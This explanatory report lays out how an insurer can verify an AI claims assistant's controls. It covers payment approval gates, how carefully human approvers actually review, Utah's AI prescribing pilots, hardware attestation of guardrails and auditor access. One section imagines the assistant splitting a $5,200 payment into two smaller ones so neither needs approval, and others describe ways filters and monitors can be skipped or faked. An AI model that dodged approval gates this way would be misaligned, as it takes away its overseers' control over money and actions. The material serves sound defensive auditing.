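The tester should send a $6,000 payment request straight to the payment service with the assistant's own credentials, as the vendor's software would if the model tried to pay without requesting approval. Asking the assistant to make the payment is a poor test, because the model may request approval even when no gate requires it. The vendor has to help with the direct test, since the insurer doesn't hold the assistant's credentials.

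The tester should first run the tests in a copy of the system that can't move real money, then run a few in production, where the settings may differ. In production, the insurer can try to pay $5,001.37 from one of its own accounts to another. The unusual amount lets the tester find the payment later without a label that the payment service could recognise.

| Test | If the gate works | If it doesn't |
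| --- | --- | --- |
| Request $5,001.37 without approval | The payment service holds or rejects it | The money arrives |
| Request the same amount with approval | The money arrives | Nothing arrives, so the payment system may simply be broken |
| Get approval for $7,200, then change the payee | The service asks for a new approval | The new payee gets the money |
| Use one approval for two payments | The service pays once | The service pays twice |
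| Leave a request unanswered | It expires unpaid | The service pays when the time runs out |
| Take the approval service offline (copy only) | Large payments wait | Large payments go through |

Changing the payee after approval exposes a common shortcut, in which the payment service records only that somebody approved claim 5518 and so cannot detect a later change to the amount or the bank account. The approval needs to name the amount, the payee and the claim, and the payment service has to compare all three with the payment immediately before sending it.

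Software that interprets approvals can make a similar mistake. Anthropic built a classifier that decides whether Claude Code may take an action, and tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent to something else as approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

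Unanswered requests need a separate test because a developer may have chosen to treat silence as consent, perhaps to stop claims from piling up over a weekend. By contrast, after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person what to do, and it stops if it is running where it can't ask anyone. Engineers call this failing closed. A control fails open if it lets the action through when something goes wrong, as Azure's content filter does during an outage.

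With the approval service offline, the tester sends a $6,000 payment and checks that it is held. The tester should also repeat the test with the service running but very slow, because developers often write separate code for that case. The tester should then restart the service and check that the held payments still need a manager's approval and don't all go out at once.

The vendor will reasonably refuse to switch off the approval service in production. The insurer can instead ask for the dates and times of past outages and check its bank records for payments above $5,000 that left during them. Finding none is good evidence only if the assistant tried to make such payments during the outages. A gate that fails closed may also make a family with a flooded house wait longer for its money. Most insurers would probably accept that delay for large payments, but they need a manual procedure for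 urgent ones, and somebody has to test that procedure too.

Because the $5,000 limit is a fixed rule, one round of tests on each route after each software change is good evidence of whether the gate works. The test amounts should include exactly $5,000, the most the vendor says can go through without approval, and $5,000.01, which should require it.

### Two payments of $2,600

Suppose the assistant pays $2,600 on claim 5518 in the morning and another $2,600 in the afternoon. The policyholder has received $5,200 without anyone approving either payment. The gate has worked as the vendor described, because neither payment was above $5,000.

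An assistant might split a payment to avoid the approval requirement without being malicious. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the software instructs the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. An assistant with less careful instructions might learn that $5,200 needs approval and conclude that two smaller payments would solve the policyholder's problem. The two payments could also be legitimate, with one for the kitchen floor and the other for a hotel.

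The insurer should settle this in the contract, for example by requiring approval for any payment that brings the total on a claim above $5,000 within 30 days. The first $2,600 payment would then go through and the second would wait for a manager. The tester should send the two payments an hour apart and then, on another test claim, at the same time. If the payment service checks both before recording either, it will calculate a total of $2,600 each time and pay both. The tester should also send another pair, one through the website and one through the call centre, in case each route keeps its own total.

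The insurer can also look for split payments in its bank records by adding up the payments on each claim and listing every claim that totals more than $5,000 without any manager approval. This takes a few minutes and covers the whole year, though somebody still has to decide which of the listed claims had a good reason for several payments.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

If the payment service passes all these tests, only the manager's click can release a large payment. The insurer then needs to know how carefully the manager considers each one before clicking.

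In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed off on claim denials in batches. A computer program had flagged the claims because the treatment didn't match the diagnosis under the company's rules. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds. According to a later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is too short to read a patient's file.

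Cigna replied that the process let it pay doctors and hospitals quickly and gave its own doctors more time for complex reviews. In a statement that OPB carried in a broadcast interview, it added that a denial shouldn't cost patients more if they used in-network providers. This may be a fair defence of automating simple decisions. But if the program's rule is good enough to decide a claim, Cigna can say that the program decides it. People would take a doctor's signature to mean that a doctor had reviewed the claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a review.

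Time per decision is a good way to find approvals that nobody could have considered, and the insurer can calculate it from the approval log. It should look at the individual times as well as the average. A manager who approves 90 payments in two seconds each and spends almost ten minutes on each of the other ten has an average of one minute, which seems reasonable. Batches need special care because 50 approvals with the same timestamp may follow an hour of reading or no reading at all.

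A long time between opening a request and approving it is weaker evidence of a careful review than a short time is of a hasty one, since the manager may have opened the request and stepped away. It helps to check the claims database, which separately records whether the manager opened the claim file and the invoice.

The insurer can also work out whether the managers have enough time. With 10,000 large payments a year and 250 working days, they have 40 requests a day, which take three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. If the insurer has set aside one hour a day, each request gets 90 seconds. Time targets can also leave reviewers with too little time. ProPublica's later article describes dashboards from early 2022 with a four-minute target for Cigna's doctors to handle a request to approve treatment in advance. Some of the doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that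 time.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. The company thinks many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval.

Suppose a manager should refuse 30 of 1,000 payment requests. A perfect manager refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Another manager refuses every 33rd request without reading any of them. This manager also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the 30 bad payments.

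Reversals, the decisions that somebody later overturns, give a little more information. If the insurer has to recover many of the payments that one manager approved, that manager is probably not checking them. But a low number of reversals may only mean that nobody reviewed the decisions. To find out, the insurer can give a random sample of 100 approved payments to a second manager, who decides each one without knowing that a colleague has approved it.

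Seeded tests are the most direct measure, and Anthropic has run a large one. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

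Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the study to argue for letting the classifier approve actions in place of the user, so the company had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own company's money. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if claims managers did three times as well as the testers, they would miss more than half of the bad requests.

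The decline over a session is probably the most useful finding for the insurer. It suggests that managers should see fewer requests at a time, and that the insurer should place some seeded requests at the end of a long afternoon. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, but the difference suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. A manager who sees the claim, the invoice and the payee on one page has more information to assess than one who sees only "Approve $7,200?"

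The insurer's seeded requests should contain mistakes that a manager ought to notice: an invoice for $2,700 attached to a payment of $7,200, a policy that expired before the flood, or a bank account in a stranger's name. The money should go to an account the insurer owns, so a wrong approval costs nothing. The managers should know that the tests happen but not when, and the insurer should at first report results for the team as a whole. If managers expect punishment for every miss, they may start refusing good claims, so the insurer also needs to count those refusals.

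Anthropic's change also shows how a classifier can replace the person at an approval gate. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have used the classifier by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The insurer's vendor promised human approval, so replacing the managers with a classifier would break that promise even if the classifier caught more mistakes than they do. A classifier could still be a useful extra check before requests reach the managers.

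### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from the start-up Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that it has three stages of review by physicians. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
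| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | An approval time earlier than the sending time, for every prescription |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | A review of every prescription within a day |
| 3 | The rest | Reviews a sample every week | The full list of prescriptions and the way somebody chose the sample |

Only stage 1 has an approval gate. In the later stages, a physician can correct a mistake but can't stop the prescription from going out. That may be reasonable for acne creams, because the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe pills. How well stage 3 catches mistakes depends on the sample size. If the system issues 200 prescriptions in a week and a physician reads 20 at random, a single bad one has a 90% chance of going unread.

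The stages are specific enough to check, but an auditor would still have to settle some details. Stage 2 could end at the 500th patient or the 600th, depending on whether the 500 include the first 100. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL they were approximately the next 500, which suggests the 600th. The auditor would also have to establish whether a stage follows the patient. If it does, and patient 40 needs a different cream after patient 101 has joined, a physician must approve the new prescription first.

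Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate is 96% and each of the first 100 patients has one prescription, physicians who read every prescription should disagree with about four. They would agree with all 100 only about 1.7% of the time. Agreement on all 100 would therefore be a reason to check how long the physicians spent reviewing them, although it would be less surprising if the system had improved since the earlier cases.

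A similar pilot in Utah will loosen its gate only if physicians agree with the AI often enough. Legion Health's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, and physicians review the first 250 renewals before they reach the pharmacy. Reviews may then move to after the fact if the physicians agree with more than 98% of those renewals, which allows at most four disagreements, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A physician who approved everything without reading would also meet that threshold. Testers could check whether physicians review carefully by inserting a few renewals that should be refused and blocking the pharmacy from filling them.

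Utah gets most of its information about Nolla from the company, which sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes. These reports wouldn't show whether a physician approved each prescription before the pharmacy received it. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the safeguards in Nolla's proposal binding, and the parties can change them only in a signed document. It also lets Nolla share patient data, without names, with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. For stage 1, such an auditor would need only the time the physician approved each prescription and the time the pharmacy received it, and should get the second time from the pharmacy.

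## Can hardware or cryptography prove that a guardrail ran?

A server's hardware can sign a statement about which software produced a particular reply, and the insurer can check that signature without trusting the vendor. An auditor in Utah can ask the pharmacy when a prescription arrived, but the insurer has no comparable outside record for its privacy filter. Test messages show what the filter did with those messages, and almost everything else the insurer knows about it comes from the vendor's own settings and logs.

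### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that runs code its operator can't alter unnoticed. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Remote attestation is a signed statement from a TEE about which code it ran. Applied to the insurer's filter, the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe works like this:

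1. The vendor publishes a program that contains the filter. Anyone can build the program and calculate its hash. Suppose the hash is a91c.
2. The vendor loads the program into a TEE. The platform hashes what it has loaded and stores the result as the measurement, m.
3. The program takes in the vendor's private material, such as the assistant's prompts. The vendor doesn't have to show this to anyone.
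4. A policyholder sends a message. The program passes it to the assistant, runs the filter on the reply and calculates d = Hash(input, response).
5. The TEE signs a statement that contains m and d. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the company behind the TEE, such as Amazon or Intel.
6. The policyholder's software checks that the signature is genuine, that m is a91c, and that d matches the message it sent and the reply it received.

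If the vendor removes the filter, m changes, and if it edits the reply after filtering, d no longer matches. The vendor can't correct either value in the statement without invalidating the signature.

The statement shows that program a91c produced this reply to this message, but it contains nothing about the filter. Because a91c requests a signature only after filtering, the user concludes that the filter ran, but somebody has to read the published code to know that a91c works in that order.

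### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed their version, Proof-of-Guardrail, to expose falsely advertised guardrails on agents that strangers run on chat platforms. They doubt that ordinary audits can expose them, because developers want to keep their prompts private and no single auditor has everyone's trust across so many platforms.

Their solution is an open-source wrapper around a private agent, with the guardrail and its configuration inside the wrapper. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so every input, tool call and output passes through it. Jin and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier from the first section, and Loki, which picks out factual claims in a reply and checks them on the web.

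They then tampered with a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed statement 100 times, and the reply shown to the user 100 times. The user's check caught all 210 changes. Ten trials would normally be weak evidence, but a modern hash function makes these results almost certain in advance, so the trials mainly show that Jin and colleagues' software compares the hashes and signatures correctly.

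The TEE made everything slower, mostly because of extra encryption and network steps.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 checks a message | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| The agent replies to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks the facts in a reply | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| The agent answers a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

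Producing each signed statement added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's check of it took 5 milliseconds. With one Llama Guard check per reply, a user would wait roughly a second longer in total. Reply times varied a lot between messages, so any percentage slowdown calculated from them is rough.

Running a guardrail in a Nitro enclave takes a larger server, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole operating environment in memory. Jin and colleagues compared a small ordinary server at $0.0104 an hour with a much larger one at $0.192, about 18.5 times as much. Over a year, the larger server costs about $1,680 instead of $91, a difference that would be negligible for an insurer but might matter to a hobbyist running a free chatbot.

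Jin and colleagues also put the agent on Telegram, a messaging service, where users could ask it for proof. In the published conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and says that the signed statement contains its exact reply. But after "No.", the visible reply continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", and the signed text continues "Do not put the whole". The agent composes the text for signing separately from its chat message, which may explain the difference, or the published conversation may combine text from two runs. Either way, a user who hashed the visible reply would have had to reject the proof, but a user who relied on the agent's line "tee_verified: true" would have accepted it, even though that line is only model-written text.

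The Telegram version also leaves the user's message out of d. This omission matters little for a long answer about crypto tokens but a great deal for a short one. If the insurer's assistant replies "Yes, your policy covers that", the signed statement has to include the question, or no one can tell from it whether the user asked about the kitchen or the car.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. It can prove that a guardrail ran, but not that the guardrail worked correctly. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe messages in their test. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but also flagged 39% of the true ones. The guardrail's code is also public, so a dishonest developer can study it for ways around it.

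### Replies that arrive without proof

Each proof covers one reply, so the vendor could run the filter for customers who ask for proof, skip it for everyone else, and still issue only valid proofs. On Telegram, users got a proof only when they asked for one or the agent offered it, so a policyholder who had never heard of remote attestation would be no better off.

The remedy is for the recipient to refuse anything that comes without proof. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large service built on this principle, in which servers handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's measurement against a public, append-only log of software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed measurement can decrypt and answer it.

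Apple makes promises about privacy: its servers delete each request after answering it, and its own staff can't read the request. It doesn't promise that a guardrail checks the answers. The same mechanism could enforce a guardrail if the log listed only software versions that contain it.

The insurer's call-centre software would then discard any reply without a valid proof. The insurer should write the checking code itself or get it from a third party, since a vendor that supplies both the assistant and the call-centre software could remove the check. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, which protects users but would leave an auditor with no replies to examine. The insurer would therefore need to keep its own copy of each reply along with the proof.

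Other companies give outsiders less to check, or different things to check. For the first release of its Private AI Compute, Google had an external auditor validate the design and left deeper independent verification for later. WhatsApp's message summaries, which Meta produces inside TEEs, may be the closest thing in use to Proof-of-Guardrail. The security firm NCC Group (2025) says its review included the instructions for "Output Guard" models and the public proofs for the TEE software and prompts. That doesn't mean a user can confirm that the guard model checked a particular summary.

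Checks on payments are harder to bypass than checks on replies, because the bank can refuse a payment made without the right key. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying AI agents' actions, shows that the record of actions is complete if only the component that carries out the recorded actions holds the credentials for them. If the payment service that checks approvals runs inside a TEE and holds the only copy of the insurer's bank key, the vendor's staff can't send a payment by another path, however much access they have to the rest of the system.

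### Draft formats for signed receipts

The insurer may want to file a proof with each claim and show it to a regulator three years later. That requires a common format. Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, each propose one. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a receipt that software inside a TEE signs after each reply. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a simpler receipt that needs no TEE.

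| What the insurer wants to know | Tsyrulnikov's receipt | Chueayen's receipt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the policyholder ask? | Hash of the request | Hash of the request |
| What did the assistant reply? | Hash of the reply | Not included |
| Did a control allow or block the request? | No field for this | Allowed, blocked or suppressed |
| Which code ran? | Measurements, which the insurer must check against the TEE's own signed statement | Not shown |
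| Did the vendor leave out any receipts? | Not shown | Not shown |

Neither receipt would directly show that the privacy filter ran. Chueayen's receipt records whether the vendor let a request through to the model, but the filter acts on the model's output. Without a TEE, the receipt is also just a signed claim by the vendor. The signature stops the vendor from changing the claim later, which is useful in a dispute, but the vendor chooses every field, including the time.

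With Tsyrulnikov's receipt, as with Proof-of-Guardrail, the insurer would have to infer from the measured code that the filter ran. The receipt usually refers to a remote attestation from when the software started, which could be weeks before the reply. It also covers only the main processor. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), as most large models do, somebody has to verify that chip separately.

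Tsyrulnikov considers sending the receipts to a public log but notes that the log can't reveal a receipt the vendor never submitted. Chueayen says the same about omitted decisions and recommends comparing the receipts with a record the vendor doesn't produce, such as the call centre's own copies.

Both are drafts by individuals and have not been adopted as standards. Tsyrulnikov's expires on January 6, 2027, and Chueayen's on February 9, unless they submit new versions. An insurer that wants receipts in a 2027 contract should therefore specify the fields it needs instead of naming either draft.

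### What the measurement leaves out

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the program in the TEE sent each message to an outside service that ran Llama Guard 3 and returned a verdict. The measurement covers the code that makes this call but not the model the service runs. The user can read in the code which service is called, and the program can verify that it has reached that service, but the user still has to trust the service to run the advertised classifier. Running the classifier inside the TEE would fix this, with an overhead that depends heavily on the hardware.

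The measurement also leaves out the agent, which the developer loads afterwards. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts, not executable code. That might suit a simple chatbot better than a claims assistant with its own payment software, because that software would have to run outside the TEE and communicate with it through a narrow connection.

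A measurement can miss settings that affect what the software does. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system before launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed what the software did while the remote attestation stayed valid. In another, the signed statement contained nothing unique to the current connection, so an old statement could have passed as a new one. Meta fixed both before launch. In total, it resolved 16 problems, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, with a written reason for each.

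An auditor can look for such gaps by changing one setting at a time in a copy of the system and recording whether the measurement changes. Any setting that doesn't affect the measurement needs some other check.

Any design of the insurer's filter needs one input of this kind, the list of customers it compares replies with. The list changes every day, so the vendor can't include it in a published measurement. If the list failed to load, the filter would still run on every reply and produce valid proofs, but it would find no customers and let everything through. The program should therefore add a hash of the current list to each signed statement. The insurer owns the customer records, so it can calculate the same hash and compare the two.

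### Who reads the code?

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it works well. Before the insurer can rely on a91c, somebody has to read the source code, confirm that it filters every reply, and build it to confirm that the result hashes to a91c. Reproducing the hash can be hard, because small differences in tools or timestamps change it. Trail of Bits says that Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains a challenge.

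Reading the code doesn't always reveal its flaws. Apple publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers and pays researchers who find flaws in it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that one of the company's researchers earned $150,000 for a flaw in the system about two years after Apple announced it. Remote attestation can't detect such flaws, because a server running flawed software from the public log still has the expected measurement.

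Researchers may also get the software late. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of adding its measurement to the log, or sooner if an update becomes available. A bad version could therefore run for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it. The log would preserve evidence that Apple had used it, which should discourage Apple from deliberately listing a bad version.

If a filter relies on a classifier, someone reading the code can check whether the program runs the classifier on every reply, but can't judge the classifier's accuracy, which depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and generally consider good. No such consensus exists for a privacy filter that one vendor wrote for insurers, so this insurer would still need its seeded tests.

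If the vendor doesn't want to publish the filter, it could show the code to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could tell customers which measurement to expect. Customers would have to trust the auditor's reading of the code, but they could keep checking for themselves that the same code was running after the auditor left.

### Trust in the hardware maker

In the Nitro set-up, Amazon measures the code, protects the signing key and runs the server. Jin and colleagues accept this because the developer already relies on Amazon for hosting. The insurer can reasonably accept it too, because Amazon has little to gain from helping a software vendor deceive its customers. The same proof would be much weaker evidence if Amazon itself sold the claims assistant.

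In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke some TEEs, and Trail of Bits points to published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's designs. A vendor that keeps the servers in its own building has that access. The insurer should therefore prefer proofs from a cloud company whose data centres the vendor can't enter.

Apple tries to make tampering with the hardware difficult and easy to notice. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the servers reach the data centre. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes extending the service to Google's data centres, where Apple doesn't control the building. The most sensitive parts there need remote attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent companies, so a single dishonest or compromised supplier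 shouldn't be able to fake the attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

Cryptography can't show whether employees followed the procedure for installing a machine, so Apple also commissioned a SOC 3 report, for which an accountant examined its controls over the system that provisions these servers.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a program produced a certain result, without revealing the program's secret inputs. In principle, the vendor could prove that it ran a particular classifier on a reply while keeping the classifier's learned numbers secret, and the insurer could check the proof without trusting hardware from Amazon, Intel or anyone else.

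The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes one zero-knowledge system for AI models as "orders of magnitude slower" than the paper's own TEE-based system. Even a hundredfold slowdown would turn a three-second reply into a five-minute wait. The time grows with the size of the calculation, so proving that a payment was no more than $5,000 would be far faster, but the insurer can already see that in its bank records. A zero-knowledge proof also would not cover replies sent without one or show how many leaks the classifier misses.

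### Tying a model to its test results

Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a guardrail ran but not how well it performs. Schnabl and colleagues instead address whether the model that answers a user is the one that passed a safety test. Cai and colleagues recommend hardware-based proof for this purpose.

In an attestable audit, the developer loads an encrypted model into a TEE, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the model's hash, the hashes of the test materials and the score. The statement then goes into a public log. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model.

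When the model goes into service, another TEE checks its hash and stops if the hash differs from that of the audited model. Each user receives a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. This protects against fraud and honest mistakes, such as an engineer accidentally deploying last month's version.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 500 questions from each of three public tests. The method worked, but the model produced only 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second in the TEE, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

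| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary processor, in a TEE | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches an ordinary processor without a TEE. By their own prices, the full method cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Most of the expense came from not using a GPU, and the TEE roughly doubled the price. They expected a version on GPUs with TEE support to cost as little as five times the normal price. Apple's expansion into Google's data centres already relies on Nvidia GPUs with this support.

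Audits are infrequent, so even the slow version may be practical. A test with 500 answers of 100 tokens each takes about seven and a half hours and costs about $3. But every update to the model changes its hash, so the developer has to run the audit again.

The insurer could apply the same method to the filter instead of the model. It would load several hundred replies containing made-up customers' details into the TEE, without showing them to the vendor, and the TEE would sign the filter's hit rate together with the filter's hash. The proof attached to each live reply would have to include the same hash. The insurer would then know how the filter had performed on a secret test and that the same filter had checked the live reply. It would still need to replace the test cases regularly, because a hit rate measured in January is weak evidence of how well the filter catches a kind of leak that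 first appears in June.

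## What can auditors with inside access establish, and for how long?

An auditor who can log in to the vendor's systems can check the privacy filter without special hardware. The auditor can read the settings on the servers answering policyholders that day, then find out whether the filter checked a real reply before it was sent. Outsiders rarely get this access, and their findings may no longer be true the next day.

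### From arrival to log entry

Suppose the insurer persuades its vendor to give an auditor read-only access to everything for two weeks in June 2027. The details of this audit are invented.

The auditor first needs a list of every route to the model. The vendor's diagram shows three: the website, the phone app and the programming interface that the call centre uses. The diagram may leave some out, so the auditor makes a second list from the vendor's access keys. A program has to present a key to call the model, and the model supplier's records show which keys are in use. The vendor has five keys. Three belong to the known routes, one to a tool for engineers, and one to a program that drafts letters to policyholders every night. Nobody had thought of that program as part of the assistant, and its letters don't pass through the filter.

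Next, the auditor compares the approved configuration, which a second engineer signed off, with what the servers are actually using. The auditor should ideally read this from the running software, because a server that hasn't restarted since an update may still be using the old file. Eleven of the vendor's twelve servers use filter rules 17, as approved. The twelfth was down for repair on the day of the update and still uses rules 15. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use, requires assessors to make the same comparison. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells them to examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.

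The auditor then looks for ways to skip the filter. Large software systems often have switches that turn a feature on or off without a new release, and a switch's history matters as much as its current position. The vendor's filter is on now, but an engineer turned it off for six hours on March 3 while investigating slow replies. The filter also has an exemption list. In February, the vendor added a broker whose reports the filter kept blocking, intending to remove the exemption after a week, but the broker is still on the list. For each exemption, the auditor records who asked for it, who approved it, when it ends and how many replies it has covered. The auditor should also search the code for any rule that depends on who the customer is, because such a rule could make the filter run only for known test accounts.

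Documents seldom explain why an exemption exists, but the engineer who added it usually can. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people, as Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

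Finally, the auditor follows live requests through the system. The sample has to come from a record made before the filter, such as that of the load balancer, the machine that receives incoming requests and distributes them among the servers. The filter's own records would leave out any reply that skipped it. The auditor picks 100 requests at random from each of the three known routes, all from the previous week, so that nobody could have prepared them. One of them might look like this:

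| Record | Entry | What the auditor checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load balancer | Arrived 10:04:12 from the phone app, went to server 7 | Which route and server handled it? |
| Model supplier | One call at 10:04:13 | Did the assistant make any calls that the vendor's records leave out? |
| Filter | Rules 17, allowed, 10:04:15 | Did the approved rules check this exact reply? |
| Outgoing reply | Left at 10:04:16 | Did it leave after the filter's decision? |
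| Audit log | Entry 61,007, allowed | Does it agree with the filter's record? |

The order of the times matters because a reply sent at 10:04:14 would have reached the policyholder before the filter checked it. The auditor can also rerun the same filter rules on the saved reply to see whether they give the same decision.

Five of the 300 requests (1.7%) have no filter decision. All five went through the twelfth server, which had the old rules and handled 25 of the 300. The filter was therefore failing on about a fifth of that server's replies, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 39%. The configuration check had shown that the server was out of date, and the traces show that policyholders were getting unfiltered replies because of it. The nightly letters never pass through the load balancer, so the auditor would have to draw a separate sample from the mailing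 records.

Live requests also show how the assistant responds to real policyholders, which an auditor's own test messages may not. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to people who worked at AI labs tended to be more cautious. However, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that sampling real interactions doesn't help to anticipate new problems. If no policyholder has yet asked the question that makes the assistant reveal a neighbour's address, no trace will contain it, so the insurer still needs its seeded tests.

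Almost all the records in these traces are the vendor's own. An honest vendor with an outdated server has no reason to falsify them, so the auditor will probably find the fault. But a dishonest vendor could fabricate filter decisions for replies that the filter never checked. Running the saved replies through the rules again would expose some of the false entries, and comparing those replies with the call centre's own copies would show whether the vendor had altered them. Neither check would prove that the filter ran at the time.

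### The four AI Assurance Levels

The last column below shows how the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues would apply to the insurer's vendor, as inferred from their descriptions of the levels.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Feasible? | What it could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system; the auditor takes most company statements at face value | Yes, the best of current practice | A route that the vendor left off its list |
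| AAL-2 | More inside information, less reliance on statements, and risks across the company | A near-term goal | False records that agree with each other |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Not yet | A careful deception by several employees |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Not yet | Deceptions too small to matter |

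The methods become more intrusive at each higher level. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's inner workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, decision records, and staff, depending on the level and scope. They recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers.

Suppose an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and each auditor costs $2,000 a day. The AAL-1 budget would then pay for five people for six to twelve weeks, and $1 million would pay for the same team for 20 weeks. The vendor of a claims assistant can't reasonably spend that much, but it doesn't need to, because the insurer is asking about three controls, not the whole company. At the same rate, two auditors could spend two weeks on the privacy filter for $40,000.

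An AAL-1 audit is better at finding mistakes than lies. A vendor that doesn't know about the twelfth server won't hide it, and an auditor who asks for every server's settings will see the difference. But an AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed Volkswagen's software, because the company said its cars met the limits and the cars passed the official tests. Only the two upper levels address deliberate deception, and nobody can yet do a full audit at either. A customer who reads "independently audited" should assume that the auditor trusted the company on most points unless the audit report indicates otherwise.

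The scope of an audit matters as much as its level. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than the public. An AAL-2 audit that left out the call centre would be less useful to the insurer than a two-week check that included it.

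No audit published since January 2026 appears to state which level it reached, so readers have to judge this themselves. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published in October by the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in the coverage of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's code and staff, which is closer to AAL-2, but they examined one system rather than the whole company. OpenAI was already changing the system during the exercise, and a week after the report it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes several layers of automated monitoring backed by human responders.

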